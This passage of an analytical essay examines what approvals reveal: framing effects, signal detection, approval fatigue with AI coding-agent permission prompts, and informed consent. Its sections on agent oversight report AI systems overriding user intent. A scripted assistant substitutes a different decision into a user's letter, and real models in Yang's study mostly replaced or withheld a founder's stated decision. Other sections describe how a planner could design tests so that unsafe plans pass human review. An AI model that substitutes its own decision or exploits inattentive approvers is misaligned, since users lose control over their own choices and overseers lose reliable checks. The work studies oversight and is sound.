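| Plan | What remains | 0.135 | 56% |

The interaction between wording and plan accounts for 17 times as much of the variance in the approver's decisions as the average effect of wording, which is a 10-point gap in approval rates and 1% of the variance. For example, putting the manual work first might bother her when her own staff would do it but not when a contractor would. An observer who compared only her approval rates would miss this and might decide that the wording hardly matters to her.

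The interaction can also reveal plans that she is less likely to approve in the favourable, automatic-first wording. She approved 20 of the 200 plans, or 10%, only in the manual-first wording. If the automatic-first wording never lowered her probability of approving, noise could produce such cases in at most 6% of plans, which is half the retest rate. The excess suggests that some plans do worse when the automatic transfers come first, which would violate the monotonicity assumption behind the population formulas. The evidence is weak, because the 4-point excess has a standard error of 2.4 points.

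The observer can use the same table to decide how to ask a second question. With one answer per plan, differences between plans account for 56% of the variance. Averaging two answers to the same wording halves only the noise, which raises the share to 64%. Averaging one answer to each wording also cancels the difference between the two wordings, which raises the share to 82%. If the observer can ask twice about an important plan, the second question should therefore use the other wording. These shares apply only to the two wordings tested, and a claim about wordings in general would need a sample of several.

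### Whether the score carries over to other decisions

A test of this size takes a lot of work, so an observer would like to run it once and then trust the approver on other matters. That would make sense if resistance to framing were a lasting trait. Stanovich and West (1998), in *Individual differences in framing and conjunction effects*, found some support for this. People of higher cognitive ability were more likely to avoid the framing effect in the disease problem, though the pattern was much weaker in other framing problems. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that Stanovich and West showed people both wordings, so the result could again reflect who notices the repetition. In 2002, Irwin Levin and colleagues separated the wordings by a week and found that need for cognition no longer predicted who was consistent.

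LeBoeuf and Shafir's students show little sign of a general trait of consistency. Seventy-two per cent were consistent on the disease problem and 62% on the candidates. If the two were unrelated, about 45% would have been consistent on both, and 43% were. But one pair of answers per problem is a very noisy measure of a person, so this comparison could easily have missed a real but modest trait.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, had much more data on each person, but they studied a different kind of consistency, which is whether a person's choices are compatible with trying to get the most from a budget. A shopper fails, for example, if she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B instead, and later buys B when A would have cost less. Chen and colleagues scored 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain on two years of meat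 and vegetable purchases, and then on 22 experimental choices in which they divided tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

The two scores were uncorrelated. In a separate statistical test for approximate maximising, 77% of the customers passed in the experiment and 23% in the supermarket, and those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket. Scores on similar tasks were correlated, however. Another 302 customers made choices about risk, sharing money with a stranger and food, all on much the same screen, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

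Some of the missing correlation may be measurement error, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a shopper's real budget is hard to reconstruct from till receipts. But different things also predicted success in each setting. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, while a short intelligence test predicted only one of the experimental measures. Similarly, Leong and colleagues found that knowing about basketball reduced the framing effect in judgments of a basketball player but not of a medical treatment.

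None of these studies tested wording effects in someone's job, but they give little reason to assume that a head of records who is consistent about transfers will also be consistent about staffing or software contracts. Her score may also change over time. In the supermarket data, correlations between consistency scores from different years ranged from 0.11 to 0.19.

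## Why an unchanging approval may carry no information

An approver can be almost perfectly consistent across wordings without reading anything. Suppose a second head of records approves 98% of the planner's proposals, whether she wants them or not, and refuses the other 2% by accident. If she rules on 200 plans in both wordings, her two answers differ on about 4% of them (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). They also differ on about 4% when she is shown the same wording twice, so subtracting retest disagreement leaves a wording effect of zero. The likelihood ratio of her approval is 0.98/0.98, or 1, so the observer learns nothing from it about whether she wants the plan.

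Her approval rate doesn't show whether her approvals carry information. A careful colleague would also approve about 98% of proposals if the planner had learned to send only plans the colleague wanted, and the colleague's approvals could be excellent evidence. The two women differ in *content sensitivity*, which is how much approval changes when the plan changes in a way that matters to the approver.

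### Discrimination and a bias towards yes

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why someone says yes to the wrong things. In its terms, approving a wanted plan is a *hit* and approving an unwanted plan is a *false alarm*. The likelihood ratio of an approval is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

The theory assumes that each plan gives the approver some impression of its merit. Her impressions vary from plan to plan in a bell curve, with a higher average for the plans she wants, and she says yes to anything above a threshold. Her *discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the averages for wanted and unwanted plans, in standard deviations:

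d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Her *bias* is where she puts the threshold.

The original head of records has a d′ of 0.76 with the favourable wording (from her rates of 90% and 70%) and 1.09 with the unfavourable wording (from 60% and 20%). So the favourable wording made her somewhat worse at telling the plans apart, but its larger effect was to move her threshold about 1.2 standard deviations towards yes.

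A strong bias toward approving can make approvals much less informative, even when discrimination is good. An approver with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold approves 77% of wanted plans and 23% of unwanted ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.4. Suppose a busy month makes her lower the threshold until she approves 98% of the plans she wants. She then also approves 71% of those she doesn't, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Her refusals become more informative, because each is now about 14 times as probable for an unwanted plan as for a wanted one. The approver who refuses only by accident has a d′ of zero, so neither her refusals nor her approvals carry any information.

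Wording dependence and content sensitivity can occur in any combination. In these invented cases, the approver wants half of the plans and a coin toss picks the wording:

| Approver | Favourable wording: yes to wanted / unwanted | Unfavourable wording: yes to wanted / unwanted | Gap between wordings | Gap between wanted and unwanted | Likelihood ratio, wording not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
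| Approves everything | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0 points | 0 points | 1 |
| Follows only the wording | 80% / 80% | 40% / 40% | 40 points | 0 points | 1 |
| Follows only the content | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% | 0 points | 70 points | 4.5 |
| Follows both | 90% / 70% | 60% / 20% | 40 points | 30 points | 1.67 |

A test of description invariance measures only how much approval changes with the wording. It therefore gives the approver who accepts everything the same score as the best approver in the table. It also ranks her above the approver who responds to both wording and content, whose approvals are at least weak evidence.

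### Changing the plan and keeping the style

The companion test changes the plan but keeps the style of the proposal. For the hospital, the automatic-first wording might become: "Of the 10,000 patient records, exactly 7,000 transfer automatically. Records office staff re-enter the other 3,000 by hand, which takes 500 hours." The sentences have the same order and tone, but the plan now needs ten times as much typing. The head of records' answers depend on the content if she approves 65% of plans like the original and 20% of plans like this one, but not if she approves 98% of both.

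The change should make the plan worse in one respect and better in none, so that nobody has a good reason to prefer the altered version. A careful approver may still say yes to both. If she has idle typists, for example, 500 hours of typing might not trouble her. The observer can ask her in advance, away from any particular proposal, what would make her refuse. If she says she would refuse a plan that needs more than 200 hours of typing, then a 500-hour plan is unwanted by her own standard, and the observer can count her approvals of such plans as false alarms.

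This partly makes up for what is missing from ordinary logs, and it takes only a few plans. If she approves ten out of ten plans that break her own limit, the observer can be 95% confident that her false-alarm rate is at least 74%. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.35, even if she approves every plan she wants.

Researchers who test language software already pair the two kinds of test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called CheckList that includes both. One of its examples is a program that rates whether tweets about airlines are positive or negative. An *invariance test* swaps one place name for another, and the rating should stay the same. A *directional test* adds "You are lame" to the end of the tweet, and the rating should not become more positive.

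A program that rated every tweet as positive would pass both tests, because its rating never changes and so never rises. CheckList catches such a program with another kind of test, which uses simple sentences whose correct rating the tester knows. In the records office, approval that never changes would also pass if the observer checked only that approval doesn't *rise* when the plan gets worse, so the companion test has to require approval to fall.

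Economists ran into this problem in contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as a clean river. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That year, a US government panel co-chaired by Kenneth Arrow listed inadequate response to the size of the benefit as one reason to call such a survey unreliable. A *scope test* checks whether answers respond to the size of the benefit.

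The bird survey may have been an unfair test because it also told people what share of the bird population was at stake, and the shares ran only from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%". Someone who looked at the percentages had little reason to pay a hundred times more. Richard Carson's 1997 review found that most studies did detect some response to scope, though economists still argue about how large it should be. An approver could likewise miss a change from 300 to 3,000 records if the proposal gave it as a share of everything the hospital stores.

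### Approval fatigue

People who face a long series of requests may stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software and ask for permission before taking actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%, though the two figures may not count prompts in the same way. At some point, 62% of users had switched the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

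Users did refuse other things, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. By the entropy formula, an answer can carry at most 0.19 bits if it is no 3% of the time, and at most 0.96 bits if it is no 39% of the time. Neither figure measures how much information the answers carry, since most of the commands may have been harmless and most of the rejected plans bad.

Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people refuse a command they should refuse. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

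If 86.4% of people approve a dangerous command, an approval can be at most 1.16 times as probable for a safe command as for a dangerous one. Late in a session, this limit falls to 1.05. Refusals carry more information. The refusal rate for the dangerous command was about 4.5 times the 3% rate among ordinary users. This compares two different groups of people, but it suggests that people are strongly biased towards approving and only weakly distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones (a d′ of about 0.8).

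The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People did better in a shorter task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who ruled on every action approved those seven 40% of the time (96 of 238), so the likelihood ratio of an approval could be as high as 2.5. Some of these approvals may have been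 sincere, since people can welcome an action they didn't ask for.

Yan asked another group to set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. About 60% of the unrequested actions then went ahead, nearly all after a participant approved them at the prompt. Setting rules in advance did not make these participants stricter when the prompt appeared.

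In surveys, many developers admit to approving agents' actions without looking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

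Approvals also become more common over months, though it's harder to say why. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

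Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. That inference looks weak, because good code needs fewer comments, so better agents would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All the agents received updates that year, and the study didn't measure code quality. Approval rates were also low, so reviewers were far from approving everything.

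Approval fatigue can spread from one decision to many if an AI company trains its models on users' approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. An observer who builds training data from a log with a 97% approval rate should worry about this loop even if no user's decision changes with the wording.

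### A letter with the wrong decision in it

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) in effect ran a content-sensitivity test, using a letter instead of a plan. The 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When another investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. Researchers had written all of the assistant's messages in advance.

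The assistant drafted a cancellation letter for 60 people and a letter that only suspended the investment for another 60, and nothing indicated the difference. (The remaining participants had an assistant that questioned the decision or asked permission to comment.) Participants could read the whole letter before sending it, asking for changes or holding it back.

| What participants did | Assistant drafted the cancellation | Assistant drafted a suspension |
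|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation letter | 53 | 7 |
| Sent a suspension letter | 0 | 45 |
| Sent nothing | 7 | 8 |

Of the people given the letter they had asked for, 88% sent it, compared with 75% of those given a letter that contained a different decision. The likelihood ratio is 0.88/0.75, or about 1.18. If an observer thought there was a 50% chance that a letter matched its sender's instructions, learning that it had been sent would raise that probability to only 54%. With 60 people in each group, the 13-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 27 points.

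Most people don't seem to have felt any pressure. On a seven-point scale of how much the assistant questioned their decision, they gave the one that changed the letter 2.57 and the one that obeyed 2.52. Of the 45 who sent the suspension, 11 said afterwards that they had intended to cancel.

The other 34 said they had intended suspension, but so did 26 of the 60 people whose assistant obeyed, so the letter may not have changed their minds. Yang asked only after the letters had gone out, so we can't tell from the answers who had noticed the change. Many participants may not have cared much which letter they sent, because the money was imaginary.

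Real models sometimes make this kind of substitution without being scripted to do so. In another of Yang's studies, a simulated founder discussed taking a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Across 90 runs with six models, the model wrote an email that carried out the decision in only 9. In 36 runs, it replaced the decision with a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later, and in the other 45 it withheld the email.

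A test of matched wordings would not detect this. Every faithful wording of the suspension letter says that the investment is suspended, and someone who sends the letter without reading it would send any version.

### Prompting people to examine a plan

If people approve plans too easily, one possible remedy is to make them think first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing essential step, and the error carried through into the draft.

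One group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who had considered the AI's assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who had considered what might go wrong accepted it most often. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants nevertheless found the question about what might go wrong more helpful.

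The statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks makes the results harder to interpret. In the raw data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both questions, the control group and the what-if group. The model reverses this order, giving the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of being accurate, and also reverses which tasks were easier. A reversal this complete might mean that the model predicted wrong answers where Ghosh and colleagues meant it to predict right ones. But as published the two analyses conflict, so an observer can't assume that either question would make a head of records more sensitive to content.

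### Influence that every wording shares

An approver can read carefully, respond to content, ignore the wording and still approve a plan she wouldn't want if she knew more. Changing the wording reveals only influences that differ between wordings. The planner could mislead her in at least three ways that all of its descriptions share:

- *An omitted fact.* No version of the proposal mentions that the 300 records belong to patients with surgery next week.
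- *A false premise.* Every version says that the old system shuts down in March, when the supplier has agreed to support it for another year.
- *A restricted set of options.* A slower transfer would need no typing at all, but every version offers a choice between this plan and nothing.

The companion test can miss these too. If approval falls when the observer raises the number of manual records to 3,000, that shows that the head of records responds to typing, but not that she would respond to the surgery if she knew about it. The observer has to vary the suspected influence itself, for instance by telling a random half of the approvers about the surgery and comparing approval rates.

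Permission prompts often omit the most important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 31 of the 290 reports it analyses as cases of "uninformative approval", in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Rewording the request wouldn't help, because the user still wouldn't know what was in the script.

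Goldin and Reck's pension estimate can't detect a shared influence either. If present bias leads employees to refuse a pension under both defaults, the estimate counts them as not wanting one. More data on the two defaults would not correct this error.

A presenter doesn't even need to hide anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as probable as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation, such as by choosing which witnesses to call or which forensic tests to order. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

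With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60.

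The planner could do the same by choosing how to test its transfers. Suppose that 30 out of 100 plans are safe and that the head of records approves any plan with at least an even chance of being safe. The planner picks a trial run that all 30 safe plans pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. She approves the 60 plans that pass, and half of them are unsafe.

She would give the same answers whether the report said "passed" or "did not fail", and she refuses every plan that fails, so she does well on both kinds of test. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, but only because of the trial run that the planner chose. She makes the right decision on 70 of the 100 plans, the same number as if she had refused them all without reading them.

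## What a changed answer shows about the approver

Suppose the two wordings are equivalent, the head of records knows that software chose between them at random, and the observer has subtracted the changes of mind that would have happened anyway. She still approves some plans only when the wording puts the automatic transfers before the typing.

The log does not show why an approver's answer changed when the same plan was worded differently. She may have made a mistake about what she wants, in which case one of her answers is right and the observer has to find out which. She may have no settled preference about the plan, in which case neither answer is right. Or she may hold two conflicting values, and each wording brings a different one to mind.

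### Whether she would call it a mistake

Tversky and Kahneman regarded framing effects as mistakes, but they defined equivalence by the chooser's own view on reflection. Asking for that view is the *reflection test*. To run it in the records office, the observer shows the head of records both proposals for one clinic, tells her that they describe the same plan, and asks whether the difference between them is a reason to approve one and refuse the other. If she says no, at least one of her answers was a mistake by her own standard.

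Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, reported that people who saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem were usually puzzled. On rereading, they still wanted the sure programme in the lives-saved version and the gamble in the lives-lost version, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to an optical illusion. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the paper gave no figures for how many people felt this way. Frisch (1993) found that, of the participants who gave conflicting answers to the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the two versions should get the same answer, while the rest saw no mistake.

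McKenzie and colleagues also describe three of their then-unpublished experiments, in which they tried to change people's minds. In the first, a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick, and a pie chart showed participants that the two descriptions were equivalent. Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of words influence her. Some participants first read an argument that this would be a mistake, some read an argument that the doctor's words reveal the doctor's opinion, and others read both or neither. The arguments made no significant difference.

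In the second experiment, participants rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once with the description "85% lean" and once with "15% fat". Forty-five per cent gave different ratings. When the experimenters put the descriptions side by side and offered a chance to revise, 15% of participants took it. They then rated how reasonable it is to answer differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, before and after reading arguments on both sides:

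| Average rating of how reasonable it is to answer differently | Before the arguments | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who had rated the beef differently | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| People who had rated it the same | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |

After the arguments, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

The third experiment used the disease problem. The sure programme was chosen by 71% of people in the lives-saved wording and 55% in the other, and about 20% of people showed a framing effect across their own two answers. Those people rated giving different answers to the two wordings at 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), against 0.1 for everyone else. This time the argument against invariance was that a hard problem can have several legitimate goals, and each description can highlight a different one. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had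 much effect.

Many people who flip, then, don't regret it. The experiments are weaker evidence that flipping is reasonable. In the first two, doctors and sellers choose the wording, so it plausibly carries information that could justify a different answer. Choosing the wording by coin toss would remove that justification. The disease experiment avoids this problem, but its figures cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question. People who have just given two different answers also have a motive to call that reasonable.

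Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got different results in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow, then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. The participants had endorsed the rules before they broke them, which may explain the difference. An observer could likewise ask the head of records what she thinks of description invariance before the test starts, though that would also tell her what the test is about.

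Fisher objects to the reflection test itself because judging two wordings side by side is a different task from acting on one of them, and a reader may interpret the words differently in each. Someone who first read a number as a minimum may, on seeing the other wording, realise that both figures are exact. If she has forgotten, or never noticed, how she first understood the number, she may then admit to being inconsistent when she wasn't.

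Fisher says this is speculation that needs evidence. It also has less force against wordings that give the total and say "exactly". The observer can reduce the risk further by asking the head of records, right after her first answer and before she sees the other wording, what she took the numbers to mean.

If she calls her flip a mistake, the observer still needs to know which answer to keep. The natural step is to show her both wordings together, in random order, and ask her to decide again. If her new answers don't depend on the order, they are probably better evidence than either of the old ones.

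### When there is no preference to get wrong

A changed answer can be a mistake about what the approver wants only if she wants something definite. Economists usually assume that she does. Under their *completeness* axiom, a person comparing any two options prefers the first, prefers the second, or is exactly indifferent. If she is exactly indifferent, the smallest improvement to either option should make her prefer that one.

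McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person must meet this standard. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which she stops wanting it. In their second example, a chooser counts one point on the first of two attributes as worth w points on the second, where w is somewhere between 2 and 3 and her values are no more precise than that. An option that scores (5, 5) is then worth 5w + 5, and one that scores (4, 6) is worth 4w + 6. She prefers the first because it is better by w − 1, which is positive for every w between 2 and 3.

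Her values don't rank (5, 5) against (4, 7.5), because the difference is w − 2.5, which is positive if w is 3 and negative if w is 2. If she were exactly indifferent, a small improvement to one option would make her prefer it. Here, raising the second option to (4, 7.6) changes the difference to w − 2.6, which can still be positive or negative.

The head of records could be in the same position. Suppose the most typing she would accept to get the new system a month sooner is somewhere between 40 and 60 hours, and she can't be more exact. At ten minutes a record, that is between 240 and 360 records. She should approve a plan that leaves 200 to type and refuse one that leaves 400, whatever the wording. Her values don't determine whether she should approve a plan that leaves 300, and cutting the number to 290 wouldn't change that. If the automatic-first wording leads her to approve that plan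 and the manual-first wording leads her to refuse it, neither answer goes against anything she wants.

An observer could look for this range by varying the number of manual records and checking where the flips occur. But an approver with an exact limit of 300 could produce the same pattern by mistake, if the favourable wording led her to accept anything up to 360 and the unfavourable wording led her to refuse anything over 240. The observer can't tell the two cases apart from her choices alone. Asking her whether she minds which answer goes on file may help, because she should want a mistake corrected but could let either answer stand if she had no preference.

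She hasn't made a mistake, but that doesn't help the observer much. The likelihood ratio compares plans she wants with plans she doesn't, and this plan belongs to neither group. An engineer who files her yes as an example of a plan that hospital staff want would be recording a preference that doesn't exist. The observer can learn that 300 records falls within the range where she could approve or refuse, but only from her two answers together.

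Answers that are harmless individually can also produce a worse result together. On Monday she approves a transfer that leaves 340 records to type, described automatic-first. On Tuesday she refuses an otherwise identical transfer that leaves 260, described manual-first. If she had refused the first and approved the second, she would have had the same benefit with 80 fewer records to type.

Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated this with a pair of choices. Most people took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

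McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt it is common outside the laboratory, partly because people tend to repeat an arbitrary first answer in similar cases. An approver who rules on hundreds of similar transfers, worded in different ways, seems more likely than most people to have this problem, particularly if she has forgotten her earlier answers.

### When each wording brings forward a different value

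A person can also lack a settled preference because two definite values conflict. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who felt he should both leave to fight the Nazis and stay with his mother. The student had no principle that ranked one duty above the other.

José Luis Bermúdez, another philosopher, argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that framing effects can be rational in such cases. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the king in Greek myth who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail. He prefers obeying Artemis to failing his army, and failing his army to murdering his daughter, although he knows obeying Artemis means murdering his daughter. Both descriptions of the sacrifice are true, and each draws attention to something he has reason to care about. Bermúdez thinks someone who can move between such descriptions and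 consider what each leaves out is reasoning well.

The head of records may care both about getting patients' notes into a reliable system and about sparing her staff. The automatic-first wording might remind her of the patients and the manual-first wording of the typing. Bermúdez's defence doesn't automatically cover her, because Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind at once, whereas she read one wording in March and the other in April and may not have looked at the plan from both sides either time. McKenzie and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Bermúdez, say that it takes much more work to show that a particular framing effect reflects this kind of flexibility. They add that Bermúdez doesn't use the idea to explain simple problems like the disease programmes.

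Fisher questions the need for Bermúdez's proposal. Part of his aim is to bring the theory of rationality closer to how people behave. If many apparent violations of description invariance turn out to be sensible responses to different information, people may break the principle much less often than psychologists think, and this reason for relaxing it loses force. (Fisher notes that Bermúdez has other reasons.)

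In *Consent's Been Framed*, the philosopher Eric Chwang considers the related idea that words such as "survival" and "mortality" change what a patient values. He replies that it would be irrational for a patient to change her values because of a word she has just read. Bermúdez could answer that the wording changes only which value the patient is thinking about, but that is plausible only if she still recognises the other value as her own when reminded of it.

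To check whether a changed answer reflects conflicting values or a mistake, the observer can ask the head of records for her main reason after each answer. She might write "patients' notes will be available sooner" in one case and "my staff can't spare 50 hours" in the other. If she stands by both reasons when she sees them together, her values conflict. If she dismisses one as irrelevant, the change looks more like a mistake. When her values do conflict, the observer will learn more from two narrower questions, one about the benefit to patients and one about the burden on staff, than from another yes or no on the whole plan, though the answers still won't settle whether she wants it.

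### What an approval reveals and what it permits

So far we have treated an approval as evidence of what someone wants, but it can also change what other people are allowed to do. *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent*, in Behavioral Scientist, cites the legal scholar Peter Westen, who describes consent as having a "moral magic" that turns maiming into surgery and kidnapping into a vacation. We call an approval *evidential* when an observer uses it to learn what the approver wants, and *authorising* when it gives someone permission or binds the approver to a decision.

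A planner can have permission to act without evidence of what the approver wants, or have the evidence without permission. Suppose the hospital's rules allow the transfer to begin once the head of records signs, and she decides by tossing a coin. If she signs, the planner may begin, even though her signature carries no information about her wishes. Now suppose instead that the planner can predict her decisions with 99% accuracy, and it predicts that she would sign. It still has to wait for her signature.

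### Whether framing undermines informed consent

Doctors need consent mainly because it authorises treatment, but many people think it does so only because it expresses what the patient wants. Framing effects challenge this view. In the lung-cancer study described earlier, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that all three groups they tested (238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians) chose surgery more often when they were given survival figures rather than mortality figures. The participants were only imagining that they had lung cancer, so the study doesn't show how often wording decides real consent.

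*Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (Hanna, 2011) argues that framing effects can make a patient's consent irrelevant to whether a surgeon may operate. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation with a "90% survival rate" but would refuse one with a "10% mortality rate". On the usual view, consenting to an adequately described operation waives her right not to have it. Both descriptions are adequate, so her consent suggests that she has waived the right, but the fact that she would have refused under the other description suggests that she has kept it. Giving her more facts wouldn't obviously help, since the two descriptions already give the same information. If framing does undermine consent, Hanna adds, we may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all.

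Luke Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, replied that a tendency to reverse one's choice doesn't in itself invalidate consent. The distinction between evidence and authority supports him. The patient's readiness to refuse is evidence about her preferences and should lower the surgeon's confidence that she wants the operation. But people normally waive a right by doing something, such as signing a form, which she has done.

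*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* adds that people consent for trivial reasons all the time. A customer may order the salad only because the waiter mentioned it and not the steak, but it would be absurd for the waiter to refuse to bring the salad. On this argument, treating consent as invalid whenever it depends on something that ought not to matter is paternalistic, because competent adults are entitled to make irrational decisions.

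Chwang agrees about ordinary purchases but not about medicine. He compares framing with ignorance. Someone can validly consent to buy a bicycle without hearing how often cyclists get hurt, or because the seller said that 90% of riders are satisfied instead of that 10% are dissatisfied. But a patient who doesn't know the important risks of surgery can't validly consent to it. Chwang tentatively suggests that medicine differs because its decisions usually have higher stakes and patients can't easily find out the facts for themselves. He argues that both reasons apply to framing too.

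He considers three remedies and rejects them:

- *Ask what she would have chosen if she were immune to framing.* Nobody can easily find out, and surgeons normally need actual consent, just as they can't rely on what an uninformed patient would have said.
- *Give both figures.* She may cling to whichever comes first, so "90% survival, 10% mortality" and the reverse order become two new wordings.
- *Use a neutral picture.* A pie chart may avoid the language of gain and loss, but her answer could depend on which slice is red. Nor is there a reason to think that the chart brings out her real preference better than the words do.

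Chwang's own standard is that the patient consents and would have consented under any other wording, which makes her a consistent approver in the terms used for the records office. To help patients meet it, he suggests explaining framing effects to them thoroughly, and he cites a study in which filling in a questionnaire on the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment eliminated the framing effect. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* is much more doubtful that explaining framing effects would help, because there is little evidence that learning about biases removes them.

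Chwang thinks that if the explanation doesn't work, whether the patient's consent is valid depends on what consent is for. If it is meant to secure a fully rational and autonomous decision, a patient who is still swayed by the wording can't give valid consent. But an honest attempt to explain the problem may be enough if consent is meant to give her a fair chance to refuse. The second purpose seems closer to what a hospital can achieve, but it leaves her agreement as poor evidence of what she wants.

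*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* also argues that, since a doctor has to use *some* wording, the doctor should choose the one that steers the patient towards what best serves the patient's own aims. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has defended a similar view. But the doctor then has to learn those aims from some source other than the patient's answer. If the doctor has misjudged them, the wording makes the patient less likely to correct the error. The patient's consent may still permit the operation, but it is a weaker check on the doctor's judgment.

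Consent can matter even when the patient has no settled preference for the doctor to discover and follow. Someone still has to decide, and the patient's authority over her own body is a reason for her to do so.

### Whether a majority that depends on wording expresses a public will

Political scientists have disagreed in similar ways about what survey answers reveal. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared Americans' answers to the same policy questions in interviews two years apart. On the questions he discussed, only about 65% of people took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random, these figures would mean that about 70% answered at random. Converse concluded that many people have no real opinion on such questions. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague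 questions could produce unstable answers even from people with stable views.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is closer to the idea of conflicting values. Zaller argues that most people hold considerations both for and against a policy and answer from whichever come to mind first. The wording of a question helps determine which ones do.

In *Democracy with Attitudes* (2003), Larry Bartels accepts that people have attitudes, such as sympathy for the poor or dislike of welfare, but doubts that these add up to the definite policy preferences that a democratic government is supposed to follow. In American surveys from the mid-1980s, between 20% and 25% of people said that the country spent too little on "welfare", while between 63% and 65% said that it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". A majority said that spending was too low under only one of the wordings,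 so a government that wanted to follow the majority would have to choose between them.

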